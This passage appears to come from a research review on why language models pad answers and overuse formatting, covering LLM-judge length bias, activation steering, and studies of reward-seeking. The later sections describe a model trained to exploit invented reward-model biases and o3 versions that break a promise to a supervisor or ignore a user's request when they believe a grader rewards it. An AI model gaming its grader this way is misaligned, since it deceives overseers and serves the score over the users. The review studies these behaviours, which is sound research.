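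The same study offers weak evidence that padding depends on what a particular model knows. Zhang and colleagues passed a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response, so the final response was verbose only if both models padded. This happened on 16% of questions for Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, compared with about 15% if the two had padded independently. For two other pairs of models, it happened on 11% to 12% of questions, compared with about 7% if they had padded independently. Some questions do lead more than one model to pad, but most of the padding isn't shared.

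A looser request for brevity shortens some models' answers much more than others'. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to give a complete answer in about 200 words. Across 330 questions, the instruction cut output by 45% overall, but by 17.5% for Mistral 7B and 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B.

A model that exceeds a word budget may be unable to count its words, or its default length may be too strong for the instruction to override. Results from Alyosify and colleagues help to separate these explanations. They combined the instruction with a mechanism that can only end a response earlier. Mistral 7B's mathematics answers still grew from 183 tokens to 260, close to the 200-word target, so the instruction must have lengthened them. Its history answers, normally 645 tokens, shrank only to 405. The model therefore came close to the target when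 its default was shorter but overshot when its default was longer. Inability to count would not obviously produce that pattern, though a history answer may need more words than a calculation.

### Requests that oppose a default format

A ban on bullet points is a cleaner test than a word limit because complying requires no counting. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that reverse what fine-tuning examples usually teach. Some ask for code without comments, and another 82 ask for unconventional formatting, such as advice on several points without bullets, lists or paragraph breaks. Language models grade the responses.

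On the 41 English formatting questions, scores ranged from 16.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to 72.7% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. A larger Qwen3 model scored 21.7% in its ordinary version and 57.9% in the version that reasons before answering. With so few questions, small differences could be chance, but this gap is large. The two versions also differed in training, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

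The ordinary version of that larger model scored 85.4% on writing code without comments. It can evidently leave out something its training examples contain, so its trouble seems specific to formatting. *Inverse IFEval* attributes this trouble to supervised fine-tuning, where annotators follow a standard template, but it compares finished models and doesn't vary their training.

A model that uses bullet points after being told not to may have a strong default, or it may be bad at following formatting instructions whatever its default is. To distinguish these explanations, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, recorded each model's default. They first collected its responses to 910 questions with no formatting instructions and noted which of 66 features each response contained, such as headings or a closing invitation. They then gave the model instructions that each contained three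 formatting requirements. A requirement opposes the default if it forbids a feature that the first response had or demands one that it lacked, and otherwise agrees with the default.

Ten recent models often failed to change their defaults, with success rates ranging from 54.8% for an older Qwen3 model to 80.2% for Kimi K3. The standard was demanding. A single opposing requirement counted as met only if the model satisfied it in every instruction that included it, and a model that meets a requirement 84% of the time will do so twice in a row only about 71% of the time. Gao and colleagues had also removed the instructions that models followed most easily.

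The most informative comparison uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B:

| Qwen3.6-27B | Requirement agrees with default | Requirement opposes default |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement at a time | 91.3% met | 86.8% met |
| Three requirements together | 87.3% met | 84.1% met |

This model's default raises its failure rate by three to five percentage points when a requirement opposes it. Even when a requirement agreed with what the model would have done anyway, it failed 9% to 13% of the time. That is about two thirds of its failure rate on opposing requirements given one at a time, and about four fifths of the rate when they were given together. The model can fail requirements that match its default because they include details, such as how many headings to use and what to call them.

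The gap may understate the default's influence, because Gao and colleagues took only one unconstrained response per question. If a model uses a list in 60% of its responses to a question but the recorded one had none, a ban on lists would count as agreeing with its default. Carelessness also contributes. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, met all three requirements in 52.8% of cases, and in 65.2% after a general prompt told it to list the constraints, plan a minimal structure and check the result.

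The results differ for essays. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models from five developers for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, ten per model in most cases, then repeated the request with an instruction to write flowing prose without headings, bullets, bold text or lists. Eleven models then produced no Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat interfaces turn into headings, bullets and bold. The twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, dropped from 5.4 Markdown features per 1,000 words to 0.9.

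GPT-4.1 complied fully here but scored only 44.8% on the formatting questions in *Inverse IFEval*, probably because the tasks differ. Essays are conventionally written in prose, and GPT-4.1 used only about six Markdown features per 1,000 words even without the instruction. A request for advice on several points lends itself more to a list. If this explanation is right, the strength of the default depends on the type of question, as it would for a context-bound habit.

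Em dashes were harder to remove than headings. Freeburg tested four models with a further instruction that banned em dashes by name. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 | 0.00 |

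The middle row is weak evidence about obedience, because the instruction didn't mention em dashes and an em dash isn't Markdown. The last row is a fair test. GPT-4.1 can write a sentence without an em dash, since most of its sentences have none, yet it used nearly four per 1,000 words after being told to use none. In essays of 5,000 words it used about seven. This is the clearest case in these results of a default overriding an instruction the model can follow. It is also evidence against the idea that GPT-4.1 uses em dashes to please the user who is asking.

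Freeburg argues that models' use of em dashes in prose comes from Markdown. He suggests that models learn from Markdown text that dashes mark boundaries, and that later training amplifies or suppresses the tendency. He compares only one model before and after this training, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from four em dashes in about 8,200 words to none. The human essays he measured ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1's rate falls within the human range.

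### Choosing between texts that others wrote

Developers often use language models as judges, showing them two answers to the same question and asking which is better, so they already collect data similar to the choice test's.

According to Borisov and colleagues, Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality. Chiang and Lee (2024) used questions that contained their own answers and so needed no calculation, and GPT-4 preferred long answers even when the long one was wrong and the short one right. Hu and colleagues (2024) argued instead that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. *AudioJudge* (2025) extended the question to speech, and every model it tested as a judge significantly favoured the longer of two spoken responses that had received equal ratings.

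Later work is more mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired each of 50 answers with an expanded version, on average about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For example, a judge that picked the longer version in 60% of pairs, the shorter in 20% and a tie in the rest would score +0.40. The paper applied the same method to pairs with identical content in Markdown and in plain prose.

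*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested, including Soumik's five. The last column of the table shows how much Markdown the same models put in their own essays when Freeburg gave no instruction about format.

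| Judge | Preference for the longer version (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Markdown features per 1,000 words of its own essays (Freeburg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 | 5.38 |
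| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 | 6.15 |

With 50 pairs, the length scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are too close to zero to show a preference either way. The other three judges favoured longer text. The near-zero correlations for the same models may mean that length matters only when two answers are otherwise close, as Soumik's pairs were by design and the spoken responses were by their ratings. But a raw correlation reflects both length bias and answer quality. If the longer MT-Bench answers were often better, a judge that tracked quality would show a positive correlation, so a correlation of zero could hide a penalty for length. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of instructions for their judges, and other instructions might give different results.

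Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, and he concludes that length alone can't explain their preferences. That follows for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred longer text only when it was more complete, but not for the other three, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also have chosen the complete answers.

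The preference for Markdown is larger and harder to justify by readability. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. GPT-4 was measured favoring bold text and lists in 2024, and later models evidently do too.

None of this establishes that a judge wants long or formatted text. Soumik and Norman and colleagues asked which answer was better, and a judge that picks the longer one may only be mistaken about quality. A teacher can give long essays higher marks and still dislike reading them. A language model can easily learn to mistake length for quality, since the two often go together in its training data. The belief that longer answers are better should weaken when the judge learns that the extra text is padding, but a liking for length should not.

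The table allows a rough check on whether a model's preferences as a judge and its habits as a writer share a source. A model that valued Markdown for its own sake should both choose it and use it. GPT-4o barely favoured Markdown as a judge but used more than five features per 1,000 words in its essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference as a judge and used fewer than one, though Freeburg collected only three of its essays per condition. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only five models writing essays, which hardly call for Markdown. Still, the mismatch is easier to explain if the preferences and habits come from separate parts of a model's training.

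### Pushing length up and down from inside

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias of two reward models by subtracting a direction, which was the difference between the average activations for verbose and concise solutions. In activation steering, an experimenter adds or subtracts a multiple of such a direction while a model writes, to test whether the direction affects behaviour.

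In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length before they answer. They fitted a linear formula to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a model's activations after it had read a mathematics problem but before it began to reason. On problems not used in the fitting, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of more than 0.8 for several models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

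They conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance, but predicting the length from the activations doesn't establish a plan. The activations might represent only how hard the problem is, and hard problems take longer. The problems came in five levels of difficulty, so a fairer test would be whether the formula also predicts length among problems of the same level.

The steering experiment provides better evidence because Sheng and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect. They subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from those for each harder level. The four differences pointed in nearly the same direction and grew larger with difficulty. Subtracting their average from the activations progressively shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount of it lengthened the reasoning and raised average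 accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The direction works at least partly by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning.

Finding an internal direction that controls length does not show whether a model writes at length out of habit or pursues length as an end, because we would expect such a direction in both cases. A model that pursued long reasoning for its own sake would have to represent how much more to write, and changing that representation would change the length. A model with only a habit would also need some internal quantity that sets its chance of stopping, and changing that quantity would have the same effect.

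The direction would be stronger evidence of wanting if it also affected behaviour other than writing. An experimenter could add it while the model chooses between two texts by other people, or decides whether to give up points for a longer answer. If the model then chose longer texts more often and gave up more points for length, the direction would look like part of a preference. A habit would be enough to explain the result if only the model's own reasoning got longer.

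Steering also has limits, which differ between lengthening and shortening. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built a length direction for four ordinary chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by contrasting verbose and terse texts. Steering toward verbosity gradually lengthened the models' reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit and then collapsed. Steering toward terseness shortened it by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output abruptly failed, often because the model stopped at once and wrote nothing. They used about ten prompts for each steering strength, so the figures are rough. Part of the asymmetry may be unrelated to motivation, because a solution can always contain more words but needs a minimum number of steps.

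### The assistant's turn as a cue

Software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with goblins suggested that a general habit of the assistant might depend on these markers. Removing the template tests this without retraining the model.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tests models for the habit of adding disclaimers about themselves, such as "I'm just an AI". It uses eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version. The chat versions received every prompt both with and without the chat template, and the base versions received plain text. Claude Opus 4.8 marked all 9,600 responses. The figures below are averages for prompts that invite a model to talk about itself.

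| Condition | Responses with a disclaimer | Responses that claim feelings or experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model, no template | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model with template | 53% | 1% |

The chat model with its template disclaims 41 percentage points more often than the base model. Changing only the weights accounts for 24 of those points, so more than half of the habit remains without the template's markers. Adding the template accounts for the other 17, so the markers are also a strong cue. Plain text may not fully remove the assistant context, because a question about what it is like to be an AI still reads like something a user would ask.

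Maczan also found an internal direction associated with disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it to the chat version without its template made disclaimers at least as common as the template did. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect on two of the models but lowered the rate by 25 percentage points in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B, so the result for that model is less certain.

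Maczan did not measure headings or length, which may behave differently from disclaimers. His control prompts include requests such as explaining how a combustion engine works, which tend to produce responses with headings, so counting the headings would be an easy first test. Freeburg's comparison suggests that models can use formatting without an assistant context. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words of essays, while the chat version used 5 in about 9,200. Assistant training seems to have reduced formatting in this model's essays.

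### Substitution and cost

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model will look for another way to produce length or format when one is blocked, or whether it will give up something else to get more of either.

Freeburg's experiment with model-written essays comes closest to testing whether a model replaces one form of structure with another. He suggests that a model's tendency to structure text shows up as em dashes when it is told not to use headings and bullets. If a model pursued structure as an end, banning Markdown should therefore make em dashes more common. They became less common in eight of the 12 models, stayed at zero in both Llama models, and rose slightly in the other two, by amounts that Freeburg attributes to sampling. However, he did not count other possible substitutes, such as paragraphs that open with "first" and "second", and the essays contained little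 Markdown to replace.

The lack of a rise in em dashes after a ban on bullets is stronger evidence against the model pursuing structure as an end than a rise would have been for it. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so ruling out the most probable format makes every other format more probable. Em dashes could therefore have become more common even if the model was not pursuing structure. Showing substitution would require a larger rise than this effect predicts.

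Sheng and colleagues also found that the final answer stayed the same length when they shortened the reasoning before it by subtracting the direction. A model disposed toward a certain total length might have written a longer answer to compensate. But the subtraction may have weakened whatever drives length, leaving no shortfall to make up. Testing for compensation would require capping the reasoning from outside, without editing the activations.

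There is less evidence on whether models will give up something else, such as accuracy, for length. In Zhang, Das and Zhang's study, models that padded were more often wrong, and the judges in Chiang and Lee's study picked long answers over correct ones. But the models in these studies were not told what they would lose by choosing length. A judge that picks a long wrong answer may believe it is right, and a model that pads because it doesn't know the answer hasn't given up a correct one.

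## Models trained to seek whatever scores highly

On the instrumental preference reading, a model writes long answers because it expects them to win approval. Judging whether ordinary models fit this reading is hard without an example of one that does. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such an example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including many quirks of format. More recent work has looked for the same motive in models not deliberately trained to have it.

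### Wanting the soup or the recommendation

Suppose a chef recommends the soup, and Anna and Ben both order it. Anna wants whatever the chef recommends, and Ben wants soup. If the chef recommends the stew instead, Anna will order stew and Ben will still order soup. Philosophers call Anna's desire *de dicto*, because it is for whatever fits a description, and Ben's *de re*, because it is for a particular thing.

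Marks and colleagues apply this distinction to reward models. A model like Ben does the things that reward models rated highly during its training. A model like Anna wants to do whatever reward models rate highly, so it should adopt a new behaviour as soon as it learns that reward models favour it.

For length, Ben's side includes both kinds of habit and a preference for length as an end. The distinction can therefore identify an instrumental preference, but it can't separate the other three readings. It also doesn't explain why a model would want high scores. Anna, for example, might trust the chef's taste or want to please him.

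### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks and colleagues used another model to write 522,670 documents set in a fictional world, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. In this world, an Oxford study had found 52 errors that reward models across the AI industry shared, each favouring behaviour that users did not want. Many concern format. For example, the invented reward models give higher scores to numbers with a needless decimal place ("August has 31.0 days"), to Korean text with a separate paragraph for every sentence, and to answers about differences that contain two bulleted lists of equal length. They also favour chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish. None of the 52 errors rewards length itself, though several reward added text, such as film recommendations that nobody requested.

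In the first of three training stages, Marks and colleagues trained Haiku to predict the documents. The average probability it gave to the right answer on multiple-choice questions about the documents' content rose from 42% to 90%.

For the supervised stage, the researchers told the model to maximise the reward model's score and let it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the planning, and trained the model on only the questions and answers. To keep five of the biases out of this training, they removed every answer in which one of the five could have applied. In the reinforcement learning stage, an automated scorer rewarded each answer for every one of the other 47 biases it exploited, but not for the held-out five.

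The measure throughout is

exploitation rate = answers that apply the bias / answers in which it could apply

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The held-out biases were a colour word in Spanish answers, compliments to the user in Chinese ones, an extra rhyme about the task after a poem, silence about climate change, and advice to call 911 at the end of legal discussions. Training never rewarded any of these for its own sake, yet their rate rose by 28 points, twice the rise for the trained biases. One or two biases that are easy to apply can dominate an average over five, but Marks and colleagues repeated the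 experiment with two other sets of held-out biases and the behaviour spread again.

### Knowing without acting

The second row of the table is the most important control. After training on the documents, the model could identify the behaviours that supposedly scored highly, but it exploited them about as often as the original model did. It began to act on this knowledge only when further training rewarded it for doing so.

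This control is weaker than it looks, because Marks and colleagues put a special tag before every document, which tied the new knowledge to text that follows the tag. Without the tag, the documents alone did raise exploitation rates. The control shows that a model can learn what a scorer favours without acting on it, but how often that happens may depend on how the model learned it.

Marks and colleagues also ran the later stages on a model that had never seen the documents. Its rate for the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the spread in the main experiment depended on knowing about the biases. A manual check found a few supervised examples that contained a held-out bias, so they trained a version with no supervised stage, and the held-out biases still rose. Reinforcement learning in that version could reward an answer that happened to combine a trained bias with a held-out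 one, so some direct reinforcement of the held-out biases remains possible.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, argues that only the model's knowledge that the 52 behaviours score highly links them. It concludes that when the model exploits a bias it was never trained to exploit, the model must be doing so to get a high score.

Some of the documents also describe AI systems behaving in these ways. One reports that coding assistants consistently suggest a variable-naming style that the invented reward models rate highly. The model could therefore have learned to act like these systems, and add chocolate because that is what such an AI does, without seeking a high score.

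### A new bias in the news

A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. Marks and colleagues gave the model a prompt with several news articles, one of which announced a newly discovered bias of reward models, and then asked about a different article. In their example, one article reports that reward models give higher scores to code blocks even when they serve no purpose, and the question is about a new solar panel. The trained model put the panel's efficiency figures in a code block.

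The documents had not mentioned this bias, so the model could not have learned from them that AI systems overuse code blocks. Other articles said that reward models favor em dashes, remarks in parentheses or the word "riveting". The article on bulleted lists had two versions, one saying that reward models favor lists and the other that they disfavor them. A model that just picks up formats mentioned in its prompt would tend to use more lists after either version, whereas a model that seeks high scores should use more after the first and fewer after the second.

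A model might also adopt any preference it reads about, whoever holds it. To measure this, Marks and colleagues attributed the same biases to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and people learning English. They subtracted the average exploitation rate for these four groups from the rate for reward models. If the model used code blocks in 30% of answers when that preference was attributed to reward models, and in an average of 20% when it was attributed to the other groups, the score would be 10 percentage points.

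The score was close to zero for the original model and for the model that had only seen the documents. It rose during the later training, for a total gain of 11 points, which is modest for a model trained so directly toward it. The score also rose, though less on average, in models that had never seen the documents, and Marks and colleagues could not explain why.

This is still the best evidence that the trained model is like Anna, because a habit of using code blocks would not depend on who is said to like them. Even if the behaviour is described as a very broad habit of doing whatever a text says reward models like, a habit that uses new information about a scorer in this way is hard to distinguish from an instrumental preference.

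Marks and colleagues also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them into many separate features, some of which a person can interpret. Two features related to reward-model biases were active at the start of the assistant's turn for over 90% of ordinary questions. Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that the start of the assistant's turn triggers broad habits. In Marks and colleagues' model, however, the features active there seem to concern reward models rather than a particular word or format.

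The company's summary goes further and says that switching such features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The paper more cautiously reports that the size of the effects made sense but their direction often did not. For some biases, strengthening a relevant feature made the biased text less likely.

### The replication on Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the same documents, without the tag, but replaced the later stages with DPO. For each prompt, they collected six answers, four from a model told to maximise its score and two from the model without that instruction. They paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest.

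DPO made the model exploit both trained and held-out biases more. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone, used in place of DPO, made it exploit the trained biases more than it had after training on the documents, but the held-out biases less.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter caused this. It was meant to remove every example where a held-out bias could have applied, but it probably missed some whose answers didn't apply the bias. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy those answers, and so to leave the bias out. DPO trains the model on the difference between two answers, so if neither applies the held-out bias, the model learns nothing about it from the pair. If this explanation is right, the result doesn't show that imitation can't teach a model to pursue high scores in general. In the original experiment, supervised fine-tuning had raised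 the held-out biases by 14 points.

The replication was much weaker on the news articles. The Llama model followed announced biases of reward models only slightly more than those of other groups, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. This test rules out imitation of the documents better than the held-out biases do, so the evidence for a *de dicto* desire in Llama is weak, even though the behaviours clearly spread.

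Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimals, recommended films, encouraged people to vote or arranged a comparison in matching lists. The feature was also active on the training documents. They conclude that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviours. But the feature already existed in the original Llama model, where it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including machine learning text. They did not report changing the feature to see whether the behaviours stopped, so it may accompany them without causing them.

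### Graders in the model's reasoning

Both models learned to pursue high scores from examples written by a model that had been told to do so. This leaves open whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces the same motive without such examples.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they change that belief and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

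They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers one style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The conflict matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The documents describe each party's preferences but not how AI models behave, so the model can't imitate described behaviour, as it could with Marks and colleagues' documents.

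The styles were matters of taste in Python, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list in one compact expression or in a loop. In other pairs of copies, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Over the o3 run, the copies increasingly used the grader's preferred style, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer tasks. When the documents instead set users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues concluded that better memory of the documents in later versions did not adequately explain the trend, and neither did the other alternatives they considered.

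They ran a similar comparison with honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise when grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents. When it learned that the grader rewards honesty, the behaviour almost stopped, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred that it finish the task. This is much like a devaluation test, and the result is what we would expect if the behaviour were a means to approval. The early version is harder to interpret. With both sets of documents, its rate fell well below where it started, perhaps because both made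 honesty more prominent.

The motive sometimes appeared explicitly in the transcripts. On tests designed to bring it out, o3 versions reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one selected example, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

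Højmark and colleagues also review Anthropic's reports on its newer models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted its output accordingly. Monitoring of its activations suggested that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, such unstated reasoning increased over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation was helping it earn reward.

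### How far this carries over to ordinary models

Ordinary models probably know something about their scorers, since developers train them on web text that includes research on length bias. The Haiku experiment shows that such knowledge need not affect behaviour, but it tested only one small model, from 2024, and the result depended on the tag.

Højmark and colleagues' results for two newer models suggest that the answer varies between models. Before any special training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favoured whichever of compact expressions or loops the grader preferred, by an average of 33 points. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap was 2 points. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the gaps were 86 and 15 points respectively. These figures are not directly comparable with Haiku's, because Højmark and colleagues left out the tag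 and took other steps to make the documents' content easier for the models to recall. But they are evidence that a model can act on its beliefs about graders without being deliberately trained to.

The evidence of reward-seeking comes mostly from coding, where tests make it easy for a model to imagine a grader. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and suggest that conversation might be the main setting in which a chat model thinks about what earns reward. They did not test answer length or headings.

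There is also reason to expect this motive to contribute less to long answers than to good test scores. In the Haiku experiment, 47 unrelated behaviours earned reward, and a single tendency to do what reward models like was a simpler way to produce them all than learning each one separately. A scorer that favours length on almost every question rewards only one behaviour, which a model can produce just by becoming less likely to stop. The spread of goblins in OpenAI's models can likewise be explained without this motive. Training with several scorers that disagree about length would strengthen the incentive to track the scorer.

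Højmark and colleagues' method could sharpen the earlier proposal to train a model on documents about its scorer's treatment of length. One copy of a chat model would learn that graders prefer long answers and users prefer short ones, another copy would learn the reverse, and both would answer the same everyday questions. If both copies could state their grader's preference when asked but still wrote answers of equal length, that would suggest habit or a liking for length. If the first copy wrote more, its answer length would depend at least partly on what it expected to score well. Researchers would also need to check whether the copies recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test, as Højmark and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, which chose the user's style.
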